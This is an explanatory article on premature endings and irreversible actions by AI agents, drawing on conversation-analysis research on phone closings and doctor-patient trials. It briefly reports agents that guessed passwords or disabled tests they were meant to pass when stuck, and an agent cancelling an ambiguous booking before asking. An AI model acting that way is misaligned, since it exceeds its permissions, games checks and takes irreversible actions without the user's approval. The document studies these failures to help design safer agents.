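# Why AI agents end tasks and take irreversible actions too early, and what research on closing conversations teaches

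## Terminal tools and irreversible actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customer calls, write and run code, manage databases and book travel. An agent's mistake may change a booking, lose a file or cut off a phone call, whereas a chatbot's mistake leaves a wrong answer on the screen. Some of these errors happen because the agent ends a call, closes a chat, declares a task finished or deletes data before the person is ready or the work is done. People handle a similar problem every time they finish a phone call, and since the late 1960s sociologists have studied how two speakers end a conversation together. Speech engineers have long worked on the narrower problem of how a machine can tell whether someone has finished speaking or is just taking a breath.

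The model in an agent only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes a tool call as a round trip. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model outputs a structured request, such as the name of a cancellation tool and a booking number. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model either requests another tool or writes a reply.

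This loop continues as long as the replies contain tool requests. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same arrangement, in which a final answer with no more tool work ends the run. So an agent can finish without anything one would call a decision to finish. This does little harm in a chat, because the person can type again, but an unattended overnight job stops at that reply whether or not the work is complete.

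*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used customer service test, gives an airline agent thirteen tools, six of which change the database. In one sample dialogue, a customer wants to change a cheap ticket, which the rules do not allow. The agent explains that it can cancel the ticket and book a new one, asks whether the customer wants that, and calls the cancellation tool only after the customer answers.

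Suppose an agent of this kind has booked a caller on a later flight and read out the details. She says "Okay, thanks", but she also wants a seat beside her child and hasn't mentioned it yet. The agent can now hang up. It can also cancel her old booking, which nobody could restore because the airline no longer sells that fare.

A terminal tool is one whose use ends the interaction or the task, such as a tool for hanging up, transferring a call, ending a chat or submitting finished work. An ordinary tool returns its result to the conversation, so if the agent books the wrong date, it may notice the date in the confirmation, or the caller may object. A terminal tool often closes the channel through which that correction would come. LiveKit's software for building voice agents includes a ready-made hang-up tool. The description that the model reads, LiveKit's *Variable END_CALL_DESCRIPTION*,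 includes the sentence "Once called, no further interaction is possible with the user." According to LiveKit's *EndCallTool*, the agent speaks a last sentence, the session shuts down and, by default, the software deletes the virtual room that holds the call, which disconnects everyone in it. A setting hides the tool at the start, as LiveKit explains in the code, "so the model can't end the call while greeting".

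A caller who is hung up on can usually fix the problem by ringing back, though it is annoying to wait in the queue and explain herself again. After the cancellation she is still on the line and can object at once, but objecting doesn't help. Cancelling and then hanging up is worse, because the one person likely to notice the mistake has gone. If the airline could have reversed the cancellation within the first few minutes, nobody is there to ask for that in time.

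### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with great difficulty or expense. Most actions fall between trivial to undo and impossible to undo. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort what agents do into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file has an exact inverse, which is deleting it. Booking a ticket has no exact inverse, but the traveller can cancel for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data has no remedy. They also prove that if a user changes her mind after an action of the last kind, no agent can fully satisfy her new wish, however well it plans. The proof takes only a few lines and follows more or less directly from the definitions, but it shows that reducing these losses requires better tools rather than a better model, such as a built-in undo or a workflow that puts the irreversible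 step last.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes. The table describes them in plain words, with airline examples added here for illustration.

| Class | What undoing it takes | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Looking up a flight |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Correcting a private note on the caller's file |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will refund for a fee |
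| Hard to recover | Help from a human or an outside process, or open-ended effort | Locking the caller out of her account |
| Irreversible | Nothing will do it | Cancelling a fare that the airline no longer sells |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: somebody must have saved that state in full, whoever is acting must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. None of these conditions depends on the action alone. A delete command that would be a disaster without a backup is therefore only a nuisance if last night's backup exists. This matters a good deal for coding agents working on live data. A delay can also make an action reversible. If the airline's system held every cancellation for an hour before releasing the seats, a mistaken cancellation would be reversible during that hour, even though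 the agent's tool call would be exactly the same.

Their experiments show how easily someone can be wrong when they confidently label an action reversible or irreversible. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. In another experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's change every time, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it. Judging actions in advance is also hard. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels in their draft catalogue of tools, his rating matched the existing label for 75, and most of the mismatches were ratings of a more serious class. He had approved most of those ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so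 the figure is weak evidence of which label was right. It does suggest that whether an action can be undone has no settled answer until someone specifies who is undoing it, with what saved data, and who has seen the change.

### Ending too early and failing to stop

An ending is premature if the person still has something to raise or required work is undone. The opposite error is failing to stop. For agents that work on tasks, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines the first error as stopping before meeting the required end conditions, and the second as continuing to reason and call tools after producing the final answer. On the telephone, an agent makes the second error when it asks a fourth time whether there is anything else.

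An agent deciding whether to hang up on a caller can make two errors. It can hang up before she is finished, which does harm *E*, or stay on the line after she is finished, which does harm *L*. If the agent puts the probability that she is finished at *p*, hanging up has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*E* < *pL*, or equivalently when *p* > *E*/(*E* + *L*). If cutting her off is ten times as bad as asking one needless question, the agent should hang up only when it is at least 91% sure she is finished. For an action a thousand times as bad as a needless question, the threshold is 99.9%. With the same evidence, raising the threshold prevents some early endings but also keeps some finished callers on the line.

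Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, measured the trade-off between stopping too early and continuing unnecessarily on small synthetic tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates. Each agent started 66 runs from a point where its answer still lacked support and 66 from a point where it had everything it needed to finish. A lenient automatic critic let the agent finish too early in 47 of the 66 unfinished cases and never delayed a finished one. A stricter critic, a language model that read the whole record, reduced the early endings to 18 but wrongly kept the agent going in 21 of the 66 finished cases.

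Liu also tried a different kind of check, which made neither error in any of these runs. Before the agent could declare itself done, every part of its answer had to point to a recorded tool result, and a program recomputed the answer from those results. This does not contradict the arithmetic, because the program had better evidence, not just a different threshold. The check took extra steps, and 35 of the 132 runs still failed to reach a supported answer within their budget. It also depended on a list, written beforehand, of what a complete answer must contain. No such list includes the caller's seat, which the agent can learn about only from her. This is why it is useful to look at how people offer each other a last chance to speak before a goodbye.

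Stopping too early is not always so much worse than stopping too late. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair jobs and then blocked their progress in ways only a human could undo, for instance by making the source files read-only. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence to know they were stuck, but they then made about 39 more tool calls on average. A few agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. When the researchers added a terminal tool that hands the job to a human, along with instructions for using it, the share of runs that used all 80 allowed steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

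The drawback was that in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over an empty repair because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults dropped from 70.1% to 63.7%. For most of the eight models this looks like a good tradeoff, though it might not to the people whose ten jobs came back empty. Whether the same tradeoff holds for an agent that hangs up on callers is a separate question, because a human engineer receives the handover and can send it back.

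### What "Okay, thanks" leaves open

When the caller says "Okay, thanks", the agent has to work out whether she has finished her turn, whether the conversation is over, and whether she wants the old booking cancelled. The agent can easily confuse these questions because she may seem to answer all three with one short phrase.

When a user pauses, she may have finished her turn, or she may be about to add "and could you also" in the next second or so. *FireRedChat* (2025), a technical report on a voice system by a team at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, points out that typing has an explicit "send" action, while with speech the system must infer that the user has finished. A wrong inference causes a cut-in, where the machine starts talking or acting before the user's turn is over.

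A complete message doesn't show that the interaction is over, because it usually comes in the middle of a conversation. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports an updated reservation and asks whether it can help with anything else. The customer replies that she also wants to cancel another flight. In their test, the simulated customer ends the conversation, not the agent. That is a sensible way to measure whether the agent gets the booking right, but a good score is not evidence that the agent knows when to end a conversation.

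Whether the person wants this particular action is also a separate question from whether she has finished talking. The caller's "thanks" was for the rebooking, and she could be done talking but not want her old booking cancelled, perhaps because she assumed it would stay in place until the new ticket arrived. She could also want the cancellation and have more requests after it. OpenAI's software reflects this difference in a small way. When an agent needs a human's approval for an action, developers are supposed to treat the wait as a pause in the current run, not as a new turn in the conversation.

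Tests that check only the outcome can miss that an agent acted too early. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the correct one, and they acknowledge that an agent could break the rules by processing a return without the customer's explicit agreement and still get full marks. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, therefore check what an agent had established before it acted. To refund one of two charges, for example, the agent must have looked up that charge, even if it has seen the same amount on the other one. When Claude Opus 5 only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, it was right in 97.7% of cases. When it had to gather the evidence itself and then take a single action, it succeeded in 60.3%. The two tasks differ, so these scores are not directly comparable. But in many of the failures across the models tested, the agent stopped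 investigating too soon or acted before it had what it needed.

Telling the person afterwards is a poor substitute for asking first. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), more than one record matched the request, and the model Qwen3.5-27B sometimes cancelled one anyway. In 63% of the runs where it did so, its final message mentioned the other match, but the cancellation had already gone through. A caller on the airline's phone line would hear about the problem only if the agent had not already hung up.

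## How two people end a telephone call

The classic account of how people end a phone call is *Opening up Closings* (1973), by the American sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks. They studied recordings of ordinary conversations, many of them telephone calls, to find out what two speakers have to do before they can both stop. The paper is an early work in conversation analysis, which uses recordings and detailed transcripts of real interaction to study how people organise talk. The closing "problem" it describes is a task that comes with every phone call, and speakers usually carry it out without noticing.

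### Why talk does not stop by itself

Schegloff and Sacks begin by noting that in conversation, one person speaks at a time and the speaker keeps changing. Whenever a speaker could be finished, someone else may or ought to start. The same holds for the next turn, so the rules that keep a conversation orderly never produce a last turn.

Falling silent doesn't solve this, because listeners attribute a silence to one of the speakers and interpret it. In one of the recordings, a speaker retells a phone call in which a man asked the professors who were paying for his room to book one for his parents as well. There was "a deep silence" at the other end, and he then said that his parents would pay for their own. Nobody had refused him, but he took the professors' silence as a refusal. Someone who tries to end a call by going silent has the same problem, because the other person may well take the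 silence as a sign of anger.

The two speakers therefore have to reach a point together where one finishes speaking, the other doesn't start, and neither takes the silence for a failure to speak.

### Why a goodbye takes two people

The closest thing to a solution is the terminal exchange, the paired final turns, such as "Bye" and "Bye", with which both people end a conversation. It is a type of what Schegloff and Sacks call an adjacency pair, which consists of two consecutive utterances by different speakers. The parts come in a fixed order, and the first limits what can count as the second. For example, a question calls for an answer, and an offer calls for an acceptance or a refusal. Once one speaker has produced a recognisable first part, they should stop and the other speaker should give a matching second part.

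Like a question, a goodbye needs a reply, though the reason is less obvious because one person could in principle just announce the end of the call. Schegloff and Sacks answer that the second "bye" shows that its speaker understood the proposal to end the call and is willing to go along with it. The first speaker can also tell from the reply whether the other person has misunderstood or disagrees.

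The timing of the reply also matters. Each turn in a conversation shapes the next, so a reply that doesn't come straight away may never come. Because the pair fixes when the reply is due, both people can tell exactly when they no longer have to keep taking turns. This is why hanging up right after saying goodbye, instead of waiting for the reply, is recognisably rude.

### Leaving room for what nobody has mentioned

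A terminal exchange isn't enough to end a call. Some of its usual parts, such as "okay" and "thank you", also occur mid-call, so the words alone don't identify it. Even an unmistakable "bye" is out of place if it comes without warning, because of how people bring up topics.

Schegloff and Sacks call the things a person might talk about in a conversation "mentionables." The other person is likely to take the first topic as the reason for the call and may later report it as such. Someone who doesn't want to give a matter that much weight will hold it back until it fits something the other person has just said, but that opportunity may never come. Engineering students at Columbia University once arranged a meeting with their dean to air complaints, and nobody aired any. "The conversation never got around to that," one of them told the student newspaper. Some matters, such as news, also lose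 their value if they have to wait for another conversation.

If either speaker could start the goodbyes at any moment, anything the other was waiting to bring up would go unsaid. Speakers therefore give advance notice with a pre-closing, typically a drawn-out "We-ell", an "O.K." or a "So-oo", with falling intonation and nothing after it. The speaker takes a turn but adds nothing to the previous topic, so the other person is free to bring up something unrelated.

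If the other person answers with another "O.K.", the two together become the first exchange of the closing, and a goodbye can follow. If the other person raises something new, the conversation goes on, perhaps for a long time. In one two-person conversation with an eighty-five-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing comes on page twenty. Schegloff and Sacks don't regard that as a failed closing, since a pre-closing is also meant to make room for more talk. But the call moves towards its end unless somebody uses that room to raise something new.

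An "O.K." works as a pre-closing, an offer to end the call, only when a topic has recognisably ended. Speakers can end a topic together when one asks "Okay?" and the other says "Alright", or when one offers a saying that nobody could object to and the other agrees. In one call, Theresa remarks that things always work out for the best, Dorrinne agrees, and a few words later they say goodnight. Two successive turns can therefore both be "okay", the first ending the topic and the second offering to end the call.

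When both people pass, they also establish what Schegloff and Sacks call a warrant, a reason to close the conversation at that point. Here the reason is that neither wants to continue. Other pre-closings state a warrant. A caller can offer to let the other person go so as not to tie up the phone, and the person called can remark that the call must be costing the caller a lot of money. Each of these appeals to the other person's interests, and each is available to only one side. In one call, the person called mentioned watching the television series *Daktari*, and several minutes later the caller told them to go back to it. If someone starts to close without any warrant, the other person tends to assume a reason, usually that the one closing is annoyed.

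"I gotta go" is also a warrant, and either person can interrupt a topic or even a sentence to say it. The other person may still add something afterwards, but unlike "O.K.", it isn't an invitation to do so. Schegloff and Sacks suspect that people sometimes choose it for this reason. This difference between the two phrases may be the most useful distinction in the paper for anyone designing a system that ends calls.

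### A closing that came undone

One of their transcripts looks much like a customer service call. A woman asks someone named Crandall, apparently a broadcaster, what something costs. Crandall guesses about twenty-five dollars. The woman laughs and says "Oh boy".

She accepts the answer in her next turn by saying "Okay, thank you." Since this comes at the end of a topic and adds nothing, it can also serve as a pre-closing. Crandall replies "Okay dear", also passing up the chance to go on, and a goodbye is due next.

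Instead she says "Oh, by the way", and tells Crandall that she likes the new programming. Schegloff and Sacks call "by the way" a misplacement marker. A speaker uses it to admit that the next remark is out of place and to signal that the other person shouldn't look for a connection with what came before. People would have little reason to mark new material this way unless they already treated the closing as the wrong place for it. The marker also makes the remark an afterthought, which may suit a compliment.

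Crandall is delighted and asks her to write to a Mr Fairchild and tell him the same thing. She laughs again. They settle the request when Crandall says "Okay?" and she answers "Okay". Then Crandall thanks her, she says "bye bye", and Crandall says it back. They close the new topic and go through a second closing with its own terminal exchange, rather than returning to the goodbye that was due several turns earlier. A machine that treated her first "Okay, thank you" as final would have ended the call before she could give the compliment.

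A topic raised late in a call can be much more serious. In another recording, a visitor to a city and a local resident spend a long time settling when to meet and whether there will be food. When the plans are nearly finished, the visitor brings up the death of a woman they both know, which went unmentioned the night before because the resident had company.

### How people move back out of a closing

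The shortest complete closing in the paper takes four turns, an "O.K." and a "bye" from each side. In longer closings, people make arrangements, repeat earlier ones ("See you Wednesday") or go back over the reason for the call. A "thank you" can show what sort of call it has been. Any of these may restart the conversation, as when mentioning Wednesday reminds someone of a problem with that day. Talk can also resume after a goodbye. In one call, a second after one speaker says "bye bye", the other says hello again, then admits to having nothing particular to say and just not feeling like hanging up. Counts of how often this happens are rare, but Dittmann (2016), in *Moving closer*, reports that therapist and patient went on talking after their goodbyes in six of the 28 sessions of one short psychotherapy.

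The sociologist Graham Button studied these movements in detail in *Moving out of closings* (1987), again using telephone conversations. LeBaron and Jones (2002), in *Closing Up Closings*, summarise his findings as a set of techniques for declining a closing. One is to ask for a new topic without naming one, as in "Is there anything else of interest that happened to you today?" Someone who asks this just as the call seems to be ending shows that they are still available to talk.

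Like "O.K.", the question "anything else?" leaves the choice of topic to the other person, but it puts more pressure on them. It is the first part of an adjacency pair, so it calls for an answer, whereas after an "O.K." the call can move on to goodbyes if nothing comes to mind. This makes it a slightly odd thing for a friend to say when trying to leave, but it is routine in service calls. Hansen (2016), in *Patterns of thanking in the closing section of UK service calls*, examined 94 calls to a housing association and observed that its agents normally check for other issues before they begin to close. Researchers have tested whether such a question brings out what people have been holding back by studying doctors and their patients.

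### Calls about one thing

Both sides usually expect a service call to have a single topic. Schegloff and Sacks point out that the end of that topic is then the proper occasion to start closing, so anyone with a second topic has to overcome the expectation. A student who begins a visit to an instructor's office with "Two things" counters it in advance, because the instructor might otherwise treat the end of the first thing as the end of the visit.

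Who offers to close first also matters. If the caller offers at a point where the topic could end, she shows that the matter has been resolved to her satisfaction, and nobody has to establish this separately. If the person called makes the offer and the caller doesn't go along, this may indicate, in their words, "dissatisfaction by the initiator with the putative resolution of the topic". They give this one sentence and no example, so it is better treated as a plausible hypothesis than as a finding. On a customer service line, the agent usually receives the call. A caller who pauses or repeats her question when the agent tries to wrap up may be indicating that the problem isn't solved.

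Hansen's calls give some reason to pay attention to how callers behave during the closing. Conventional thanks appeared in the closing of 89 of the 94 calls, and callers produced two thirds of them. In four of the five calls without any, the tenant had rung to complain, so a missing "thank you" may be informative. Hearing one is much weaker evidence about whether the caller got what they needed. In one transcript, a tenant had rung about a broken boiler that was still under warranty with the company that installed it. Just as the agent was about to transfer him to that company, he brought up his rent. She gave him his balance, cut short what sounded like the start of another question, and put him through without checking whether there was anything else. He thanked her twice before the call ended, but it isn't clear from the transcript whether he had found out what he wanted to know.

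### Whether conversations end when people want them to

The way people close conversations is an imperfect model for machines, because conversations often don't end when people want them to. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and three colleagues published two studies of this in 2021, which he describes in *Do conversations end when people want them to?* on Experimental History. In the first, 806 people recalled their most recent conversation. Only 17% said it had ended when they first felt ready, while 48% said it had gone on too long and 34% had never felt ready for it to end. In the second, 183 pairs talked in a laboratory for between one and 45 minutes. The researchers had to interrupt 57 pairs who were still talking at the limit. Among the others, 16% of people got the ending they wanted, 52% would have stopped sooner and 31% would have gone on. The Harvard Gazette (2021) reported that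 only about 2% of conversations ended when both partners wanted.

No procedure could have satisfied both people in most of these pairs. On average, they wanted to stop ten minutes apart and misjudged each other's preference by nine minutes. Mastroianni compares a conversation to a highway with widely spaced exits, where people leave a little before or after they would like because they can't politely leave in between. This fits Schegloff and Sacks's account, in which speakers have to wait for a topic to end before using a pre-closing such as "O.K."

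An article in The Conversation (2021) celebrates the 2% because it means that the other 98% were cooperating until they could part without hurting each other. That seems generous, since two people can cooperate while both are bored. Still, cooperation is closer to what closings achieve, which is to let two people agree to stop now, after each has had a chance to speak. Nothing in Schegloff and Sacks suggests that closings happen at the most enjoyable minute. Mastroianni's participants said how long they had wanted to talk, not whether they had left anything important unsaid. Someone calling an airline, for example, may want a shorter call and still need a seat beside her child.

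So the studies give strong reason not to guess when someone wants to end a conversation, but little reason not to offer them a last chance to speak. People sitting in the same room as their partner guessed badly, and Mastroianni doubts that there is any tell a human could easily detect. Even after someone says "Well, it's been great talking to you!", he writes, the moment when they really wanted to leave could be long past or far off. An agent on a phone line has fewer cues than the people in the room did, so it would do better to ask.

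The figures have some weaknesses. Schroeder (2021), in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor*, wonders whether the wish to leave is just a passing moment of boredom, but in a follow-up study, 91% of the people who had felt ready to leave said the feeling lasted until the end. The first study relied on memory, and 88% of its conversations were between people who had known each other for at least a year, according to a commentary on Loughborough University's website. None of the conversations took place by telephone, although several news stories said they did. People whose conversation ended too soon were as happy as those who thought it ended at the right time. That result concerns small talk and would be a bad guide for service calls, because a customer cut off before she gets her seat hasn't got what she called for.

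### How far the recordings reach

Schegloff and Sacks called their report preliminary. They printed only a small selection of transcripts because space was limited, and they gave no counts, so the paper shows that people do these things but not how often. They limited their analysis to conversations whose end is also the end of the encounter, as on the telephone. This excludes a family in a living room, colleagues who share an office, or passengers in a car, who can fall silent and start again without a greeting or a goodbye. A text chat left open on a screen is arguably more like the shared office than the phone call, so a long silence in it means little.

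LeBaron and Jones object that audio recordings of two people leave out bodies, objects and bystanders, all of which helped to end the chance reunion they filmed in a beauty salon. This is a serious gap for studying face-to-face talk, but it matters less for a voice agent, which also receives only sound.

Habits also differ between places. Placencia (1997), in *Opening up closings*, analysed 73 calls recorded at a household in Quito and found much the same procedures as in the American recordings, with some differences. Older speakers took longer over their closings, and in some service calls one side never said goodbye. She presents these differences as evidence against a claim that the procedures are universal, but Schegloff and Sacks had declined to say whether it mattered that their speakers used American English. Hansen cites an older study of calls to an American university switchboard,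 where people did not normally exchange goodbyes either. None of the callers in these studies was knowingly talking to a machine, and people may be more abrupt with one.

### The turn after "Okay, thanks"

The airline caller's "Okay, thanks" comes at the end of a topic, in a call that both sides probably expected to be about one thing. On Schegloff and Sacks's account, that makes closing the most likely next step. But she may only be confirming that she heard the details, or she may not have finished her turn, which the speech software has to determine. If she is passing, the agent can use the next turn. Crandall's caller said nearly the same words and then thought of something else. The agent can't estimate how likely this is from Hansen's figures, because she counted thanks only in closings.

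The agent also has a mentionable of its own, the old booking. Nobody has proposed cancelling it yet, so the agent should next ask something like "Your original booking is still active, and if I cancel it I can't get that fare back. Do you want me to cancel it?" When she has answered, the agent can ask whether she needs anything else for the trip. It should ask the two questions in separate turns, because a single "no" after both would be hard to interpret. "No, that's it" justifies a goodbye much better than "Okay, thanks", because it answers the question of whether she needs anything else.

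The goodbye still takes two people. A hang-up tool like LiveKit's, which ends the session after the agent's last sentence, gives the caller no chance to reply unless she has already said goodbye. Keeping the line open for a few seconds would give her time to say "bye", or "oh, by the way" and ask about the seat. But the agent shouldn't require a "bye" before hanging up, because some callers never say it.

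## What happened when doctors asked about further concerns

Asking the airline caller whether she needs anything else helps only if it gets her to mention the seat. A recording of a phone call doesn't show what a caller meant to say but didn't. Studies of doctors can get around this by having patients write down their concerns before the visit and comparing the list with what the doctor and patient discussed.

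### One word in the question

The sociologist John Heritage and four colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007). Twenty family physicians in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town took part, with 224 patients who had come about an acute condition. Each physician first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then showed the physicians a training video and randomly assigned each one a question to ask in about seven more visits, after the patient had described the main complaint. The question was either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything". A concern counted as unmet if the patient had listed it before the visit and the visit never dealt with it.

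Among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes when asked about "something else" and 53% when asked about "anything else", according to a US government summary of the study, *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*. In ordinary visits, 37% of these patients left with an unmet concern that wasn't trivial, and physicians had asked fewer than 5% of them whether there was more. Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns. The odds ratio was 0.154, which would lower a rate of 37% to about 8%, consistent with the 78% reduction. Neither question made visits longer.

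Heritage and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between asking about "anything else" and asking nothing (p = 0.122), but that doesn't show that the question is useless. Only about 70 patients heard each wording. If some 40% of them had several concerns, the usual share in such visits, the comparison between 90% and 53% involves roughly thirty patients on each side. More than half of those who heard "anything else" said yes, so a larger trial might well have found a modest benefit. The evidence for "something else" is stronger, though it comes from only about ten physicians.

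Neither question led patients to raise more concerns that they hadn't listed in advance. Asking got them to say what they had come to say. This should somewhat reassure a company that worries a checking question will create extra work for its agents.

Heritage's proposed explanation is that the word "any" carries a negative association into the question, subtly suggesting to the patient that the doctor expects a "no". Linguists describe "any" as having negative polarity because it belongs mostly in negative sentences. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" and "I have some pain", but not "I have any pain". Textbooks on medical interviewing had recommended the "anything" version of the question.

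In *Do English affirmative polar interrogatives with any favor negative responses?*, the linguists Elizabeth Couper-Kuhlen, Sandra Thompson and Barbara Fox dispute the general claim that questions with "any" favour a "no". They point out that the evidence for it came largely from medical conversations. They find that in everyday talk, the favoured answer depends on what the speaker is doing with the question and where in the conversation it comes. Requests and offers with "any" tend to favour a "yes", and challenges a "no". "Is there anything else I can help you with?" is at least partly an offer, so on their account it may not discourage a caller from raising something else.

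The American figures give a rough idea of how far to trust a "no". Suppose that 40% of people have something more to raise, that they answer as those patients did, and that everyone else says no. After a "no" to "anything else", there is still a 24% chance that the person has more to raise. After a "no" to "something else", the chance is 6%. An agent that should be 91% sure before it hangs up could therefore rely only on a "no" to "something else". Real callers may answer quite differently, but an agent shouldn't treat a polite "no" as proof that the caller has nothing left to raise.

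### A British trial with little left to find

In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues tried something similar with 21 general practitioners (GPs) and 320 patients in the south of England. They randomly assigned the GPs to ask "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", to ask the same question with "some" instead of "any", or to consult as usual. The GPs assigned a question each had a reminder sticker in the room, and recordings showed that they asked it as instructed in 86 to 88% of consultations.

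The wording made no apparent difference, but only nine of the 252 patients with complete data reported leaving without raising everything they had planned to. Three were in the control group, four in the "some" group and two in the "any" group. Leydon and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 30% between groups, but under 4% of patients had left anything unsaid, so no question could have improved much on that. If 40% of American patients had several concerns and 37% of those had one unmet, the comparable American figure is around 15% of all patients.

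In about half of the recorded consultations without the trained question, patients brought up a further issue or mentioned that they had a list before the GP asked, which may explain why so little was missing. The GPs had volunteered and were interested in communication, 82.5% of the patients reported high health literacy, and the trial excluded people who weren't fluent in English. Such patients probably need the least prompting from a doctor. The trial also included long-standing problems and appointments booked well ahead, whereas the American trial covered only acute conditions.

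The British study also used a different measure. It compared the number of concerns patients had planned to raise with the number they later reported discussing, so a patient who dropped one concern and thought of another would apparently have counted as having raised everything. Because this was a feasibility study, the paper gives only descriptive statistics, with no test of whether the groups differed. For these reasons, the study is weak evidence against the American result, though it is a good reason not to expect the same effect everywhere.

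Consultations in the "some" group averaged 11.6 minutes, compared with 10.2 in each of the other groups. Leydon and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful increase, but a GP with ten-minute appointments might.

They also conclude that when doctors ask the question may matter more than how they word it. Their trial can't show this, because both groups of GPs asked at the same early point, after the first complaint and before exploring it, as did the American physicians. So neither trial tested a checking question at the end of a visit, when a customer service agent would normally ask one.

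### Early and late questions

Doctors normally ask late as well. Summers, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Soliciting additional concerns in the primary care consultation*, interviewed 18 of the British GPs, who said that traditional training had taught them to ask near the end of the consultation. Some had already stopped doing this. One described spending ten minutes on a minor complaint and then hearing about a major one in the last minute, and another mentioned patients who bring up a breast lump with a hand on the door.

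*Agenda-setting revisited* (Robinson, Tate and Heritage, 2016) examined recordings of 407 American visits in which nobody had told the doctors what to ask. The doctors asked a further question in 131 of them, but only three times immediately after the main complaint. The table separates questions that allowed for new concerns ("Any other concerns?") from those that invited only questions ("Do you have any questions?"). "Early" means before the doctor had finished taking the patient's history.

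| Question | Times asked | Patient raised something | Patient raised a new medical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| About concerns, early | 22 | 11 | 7 |
| About concerns, late | 51 | 12 | 6 |
| "Any questions?", nearly always late | 58 | 4 | 0 |

The numbers are small, and the timing wasn't randomized. Some patients who were asked late had probably raised everything already, which would make late questions look worse than they are. The bottom row is still useful to anyone writing an agent's script, because patients seem to have taken "any questions?" to mean questions about what the doctor had just told them, and an airline caller could easily do the same.

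A concern raised late is also likely to get a worse response. *Physician response to "by-the-way" syndrome in primary care* (2009) reports on 92 videotaped visits to an academic clinic. In 39% of them, the patient raised a new problem as the visit was closing. Doctors gave no answer to the patient's question in 22% of cases, rising to 38.5% when the question was about the patient's emotional or social life. The study doesn't compare these responses with how doctors would have answered the same questions earlier in the visit, but a doctor with another patient waiting has an obvious reason to be brief.

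*Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Marvel, Epstein and colleagues, 1999) analyzed recordings of 264 visits to experienced family physicians in the United States and Canada. Patients brought up a new concern after the history-taking in 34.9% of visits where the physician had never asked what they wanted to discuss, and in 14.9% of visits where the physician had asked. An opening "What brings you in today?" counted as asking, so the study did not test "anything else?" in particular. The physicians typically steered patients towards one problem after 23 seconds. Patients who got to finish their opening statement needed only about six seconds more on average.

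Marvel and colleagues nevertheless doubt that doctors should always insist on a full list at the start. Patients may hold back an emotional subject until they trust the doctor, and some concerns don't occur to them until later. In 34 of the visits, the doctor asked an open question about one problem ("Tell me more about the leg pain") and then returned to "Anything else?" before moving to narrower questions. Doctors with extra communication training conducted most of these visits.

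In 25 of the visits that Robinson and colleagues studied, the doctor asked a second or third time later in the visit, and no patient added anything. The study of by-the-way problems seems to support repeated asking, since 32% of the doctors whose patients raised no late problem had asked about the agenda at least twice, compared with 11% of those whose patients did raise one. Both findings could be right, because asking twice over the course of a visit may bring out every concern before the end, leaving patients nothing to add if the doctor asks again at the door. The second finding is only a correlation, though, and patients who readily list their concerns may also prompt doctors to ask more questions.

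Even a well-timed question can fail if the patient thinks it covers less than the doctor intended. In *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, Robinson and Heritage analysed 144 videotaped visits and found that patients took early questions about "other issues" to mean new problems. They tended to leave out conditions a doctor had already diagnosed, and with them much of their chronic care. Similarly, the airline caller might not count the seat as "something else" if she sees it as part of the booking she has just discussed. Asking "Is there something else you need for this trip, such as seats or bags?" would make it clearer that the seat counts.

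### When an agent should ask

An agent has a stronger reason than a doctor to ask about further concerns early, because its first actions may limit what it can do later. If the caller mentions only after the rebooking that she needs to sit beside her child, her new flight may have no adjacent seats left. Had the agent known at the start, it could have looked for a flight with two seats together.

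*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured how quickly such information stops being useful. The researchers gave agents incomplete instructions, then supplied the missing information at set points in more than 6,000 runs. Clarifying the goal helped almost not at all once the agent was more than 10% of the way through. The score, which credits a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds, fell from 0.78 to the level without any clarification. Details about the inputs still helped somewhat until about halfway. Past the midpoint, agents did worse with a clarification of any kind than with none.

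Despite these results, an agent can still have good reason to ask at the end. The researchers supplied correct answers themselves, so the study measures how much an answer helps, not whether a person would think to give it. The study also concerns information needed for the current task. A request that doesn't depend on the earlier work, such as a vegetarian meal on the new flight, can come last with little harm. Some requests can't come first. For example, the caller may discover that her new flight lands after the last train only when she hears the details.

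So an agent should usually ask twice. Before it changes anything, it should ask what else the caller wants from the trip, so that it can plan the whole job. Before it ends the call, it should ask again, to catch anything she has thought of since. This second question serves as a pre-closing. The agent should still ask her separately to approve a particular action, such as cancelling the old booking.

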